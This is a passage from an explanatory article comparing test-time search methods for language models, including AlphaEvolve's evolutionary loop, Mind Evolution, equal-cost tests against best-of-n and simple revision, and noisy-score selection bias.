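| One solution, chosen at random | 35.5% | 38.5% |
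| Majority vote over four | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| At least one of four correct | 47.2% | 50.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the outlines made results worse on all three measures. Afterwards they helped, but mostly by making each solution better. Going from one solution to the best of four adds 12.1 points with outlines and 11.6 without them, so greater variety accounts for only about half a point of the 3.4-point lead in the last row. The reward may partly explain why variety added so little, because it depends on average accuracy and not on how much the outlines differ.

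The difference in variety was clearer with more samples. Across 256 solutions to each problem, the model with outlines averaged 27.6 different answers, compared with 23.5 for the baseline. The outline model's correct solutions were also about 15% shorter, which offsets some of the extra computation needed to write the outlines.

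## Does repeated revision with an outside score beat sampling alone?

A model that revises its own answers tends to produce near-copies of them. Evolutionary search is meant to avoid this. A program scores every complete candidate and keeps a stored population of them for the model to build on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found new mathematical results this way. In tests at equal cost, revising candidates in response to their scores often does better than independent sampling, but there is little evidence that an elaborate population does better than simple revision.

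### How the loop works

AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs. The user supplies a first program, which can be very basic, and a function that runs any candidate and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. A controller program draws a parent from the stored programs, along with a few others that serve as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt that contains these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided.
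3. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
4. An evaluator runs the new program and scores it, starting with easy tests so that weak programs fail cheaply.
5. The controller stores the new program and its score, and later rounds may build on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares repeated revision to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the score serving as fitness. The loop scores only complete programs, so unlike a search over partial chains, it doesn't need to estimate how promising an unfinished one is.

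AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines, using small models and millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded. For AlphaEvolve, he counts thirteen, in addition to matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google.

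### Keeping the population varied

A search that always revises its best candidate is hill climbing, with a language model making the changes. An early program that happens to score well can become the starting point for all later revisions, even if revising a different kind of program would have led to a higher score.

One remedy is to divide the population into islands, groups that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange candidates. Separate islands are less likely to all get stuck in local optima than a single population is, much like several restarts of a random walk. However, each island gets only a share of the budget.

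Another remedy, the MAP-Elites algorithm, sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each. The types can depend on properties such as program length and code complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A short program scoring 70 then survives alongside a long one scoring 80, because it competes only with other short programs. AlphaEvolve combines ideas from MAP-Elites and islands. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel on different measures have different structures.

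Restarts are a third option. Some systems start again from the problem statement, as independent sampling does. Others replace the weakest islands with copies of the best candidates from other islands, which raises the average score but can reduce variety.

Repeated revision with an outside score doesn't help if the model keeps proposing the same change. *TurboEvolve* (2026) points out that repeated calls with similar parent programs can return near-duplicates, because no call has access to what the others produced. It therefore asks the model for several distinct programs in one response.

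### A faster way to multiply matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 multiplications of numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. Saving one more matters for large matrices, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and use the same method to multiply the blocks. The number of multiplications for n × n matrices then grows as n^2.79 instead of n^2.81. For 56 years, nobody had found a method with fewer than 49 multiplications that worked for real or complex numbers and could be repeated in this way.

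A fixed 16 × 16 × 16 array of numbers can represent 4 × 4 matrix multiplication. A method with R multiplications corresponds to a way of writing that array as a sum of R simple terms, each built from three lists of 16 numbers. Finding a method with 48 multiplications is therefore a search for 2,304 numbers. A standard program starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to bring the sum closer to the array. It may stop at a local optimum, where the sum is close to the array but not equal to it.

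AlphaEvolve started with a standard program of this kind and evolved the program instead of searching for the numbers directly. To score a candidate, the evaluator ran it on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. The score combined the smallest number of terms the program reached with the share of starting points from which it got there. The share is useful because the number of terms is a whole number that may stay the same for many rounds. A program that reaches 49 terms from 30% of its starting points scores higher than one that does so from 10%, so progress can show up in the score before any program reaches 48. The evaluator also rounded every value to an integer or half-integer to ensure that a successful method was exact.

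The program that found a way to multiply complex matrices with 48 multiplications was the product of 15 mutations. Some changed the optimiser and shrank the random starting values to a fifth of their former scale. Others added a penalty for values far from an integer or half-integer. Several added randomness, including noise that fell to zero during the run, much as the temperature does in simulated annealing. The language model had therefore added standard techniques for escaping local optima to the program it was revising. In all, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

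A simplified calculation shows why building on earlier programs could matter. Suppose each of 15 useful changes has a one in 20 chance of appearing in a revision, and the score rises after each one. Accumulating them one at a time would take about 300 attempts on average, while getting all 15 at once through independent rewrites would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts. But if the score rose only after the fifteenth change, it could not be used to select the earlier ones, and most of this advantage would disappear.

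Novikov and colleagues tested this with a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the model the same initial program every time. This version did significantly worse than the full system for the same share of the compute budget, both on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The result is good evidence that building on earlier programs helps, but it does not show that islands or archives help, because the test had no version that only revised one program repeatedly.

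Later work also reused the solutions that programs had found. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), each candidate program ran for about five hours on one GPU. Results were better when a program started from the best solution its parent had found.

### Evolving plans in ordinary language

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mind Evolution, which evolves written answers, such as travel itineraries, rather than programs. A program checks each plan against constraints such as the budget and the available flights, then returns a score and a description of what is wrong. The model first critiques one or more parent plans, then takes the role of author and writes a revised plan.

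The default search has four islands and up to ten generations. In each generation, every island holds five conversations of four revisions each, which gives at most 4 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 800 plans. The search draws parents at random, favouring high scores but still allowing low ones. If the chance of drawing a plan with score f is proportional to exp(f), a plan with a score of −1 is about seven times as likely to become a parent as one with a score of −3. One conversation in six starts without parents. After each generation, the search copies each island's five best plans to the next island. Every three generations, it clears the two islands with the lowest average scores and refills them with good plans that the model has picked to differ from one another.

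Lee and colleagues compared this with best-of-n, which drew up to 800 independent plans, and with sequential revision, which revised ten separate plans for up to 80 turns each. All three methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same checking program. The table shows the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem. In the last task, the model had to hide a coded message in a poem, story or essay.

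| Task | Best-of-n | Sequential revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% ($0.47) | 82.8% ($2.75) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Trip Planning | 77.2% ($0.10) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
| Meeting Planning | 69.4% ($0.39) | 62.0% ($2.53) | 85.0% ($0.52) |
| Hidden messages | 1.0% ($0.19) | 19.8% ($3.20) | 46.5% ($0.33) |

Mind Evolution solved the most problems on every task. It cost somewhat more than best-of-n on three of the four tasks, but the differences in cost were small compared with the differences in the number of problems solved.

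However, best-of-n never received the written feedback describing what was wrong. Lee and colleagues suggest that this hurt it on TravelPlanner, where some rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, appear only in that feedback. They also tested Mind Evolution on that benchmark with parts removed. Without the written feedback and the model's choice of varied plans for resets, success fell from 95.6% to 76.1%. When they also removed the critique and its task-specific instructions, it fell to 46.1%, so a population and a score alone did worse than best-of-n, which reached 55.6%. Most of the benefit came from giving the model information about its mistakes and having it analyse them.

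Dividing the plans into islands appeared to help. On trips to ten cities, a search with four islands solved 87.5% of problems, while a search with a single population and the same total of 800 plans solved 77.4%. But the full set of 320 problems covers eight different trip lengths, measured in cities, so this comparison probably used only about 40 problems, and the gap would then be about four problems.

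### Tests at equal cost

AlphaEvolve is not open source, so most independent tests use similar open systems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared one of these, ShinkaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method was best-of-n. The other sampled a batch of programs, put a random selection of those that ran successfully into the next prompt, regardless of score, and repeated this for a few generations. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

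Best-of-n did better than ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and did worse on five. The simple revision method did better than ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and did worse on three. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these results could be due to luck. The results also do not show that a simple method could replace AlphaEvolve at a larger budget. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402.

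How the researchers stated a problem could matter more than the search method. On a problem from Fourier analysis, all three methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). After the researchers reformulated the problem to include a larger class of functions, all three reached 0.3482. Expert hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with hints, but in only one of three without them.

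Gideoni and colleagues also used ten programming contests that score each program and have no known perfect solution. With 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. On ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, simple revision matched or beat the specialised system AIDE on six, while best-of-n did so on only two.

These comparisons held money, the number of programs or time equal. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gave every method 600,000 tokens per problem, counting every call, including those that wrote no program. The researchers tested the methods on 40 programming contests of the same kind, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One method, "short revision runs", wrote a program from the problem statement, revised it for up to six turns in response to test results, and then started again. FlashEvolve, the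 researchers' own method, was similar but usually started new runs from the best program so far.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| One long chain of revisions | 36 | 1,458 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Short revision runs | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |

Short revision runs beat best-of-n by 133 points and ShinkaEvolve by 158, both more than chance would explain. ShinkaEvolve did worse partly because its prompts included several stored programs, so each program it tested used about 22,000 tokens, compared with 11,000 for short revision runs and 6,000 for best-of-n. It also gained less from each program. With twice the tokens, it tested more programs than FlashEvolve but still scored 108 points lower. OpenEvolve, another system with an archive, scored about 200 points below both FlashEvolve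 and short revision runs in a separate comparison.

Neither starting from the best program nor FlashEvolve's rule for restarting with a different algorithm made a clear difference. The restarts changed the kind of algorithm 86% of the time, compared with 66% for runs that began from the best program, but this extra variety did not measurably raise the score. In nine of 18 runs on one contest, FlashEvolve got stuck building on its best program, which passed no tests, and ended with a score of zero.

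The advantage over best-of-n was less consistent elsewhere. On a set of ten newer contests, best-of-n scored 75.2% and short revision runs 73.2%, effectively a tie. With GPT-5.2 on the original 40 contests, short revision runs again beat best-of-n, by 78 points, but with Gemini 3 Flash all the methods were close. FlashEvolve's lead over best-of-n on the original contests came largely from the ten problems the researchers had used to develop it. That lead averaged 260 points on those ten and 67 on the other 30, where it could be due to chance.

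Xu and colleagues ran their own versions of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on about four dollars per problem, a small budget for such systems. An archive might be worth its cost in a longer search, when simple revision has stopped finding improvements, but the available comparisons at equal cost do not establish that it is.

### When the score is noisy

An evaluator that checks a mathematical construction gives the same score every time, but other scores depend on chance. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores will tend to pick a lucky candidate. Suppose 50 equally good candidates each have a true accuracy of 40%, and an evaluator tests each on 90 independent questions. The top scorer will appear to have an accuracy of about 52%.

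Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they used evolutionary search and best-of-n to design procedures for answering AIME questions. The chosen procedures scored more than ten points lower on new questions than on the ones used to select them, and all of them did worse on the new questions than a plain majority vote. Retesting the most promising candidates on more questions led to a better choice. More rounds of revision would not fix this problem, because they create more chances for a procedure to score well by luck.

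### Proofs from a single prompt

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced new results on open problems from an unreleased model, with some proofs in Lean. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems tried. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The results show that a strong model can make progress on open problems, apparently without an outside program that scores and recombines its attempts.

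OpenAI disclosed that most results took an average of about three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking compute", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all the solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 per result.

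Neither figure gives the length of a chain of thought. Three hours of compute could include work done in parallel, and an agent given one prompt can try and abandon many approaches before it answers.

The success rate is also inconclusive. The model produced a group of results for about 9% of the problems it tried, but researchers would need repeated runs on the same problems to learn how many more it would solve with further attempts.

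To find out whether run length was the cause, researchers would also have to split the same compute into shorter attempts, such as 18 ten-minute runs instead of one three-hour run, and check all the resulting proofs. Outsiders cannot do this while the model is unreleased. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that researchers have objected to the lack of access.
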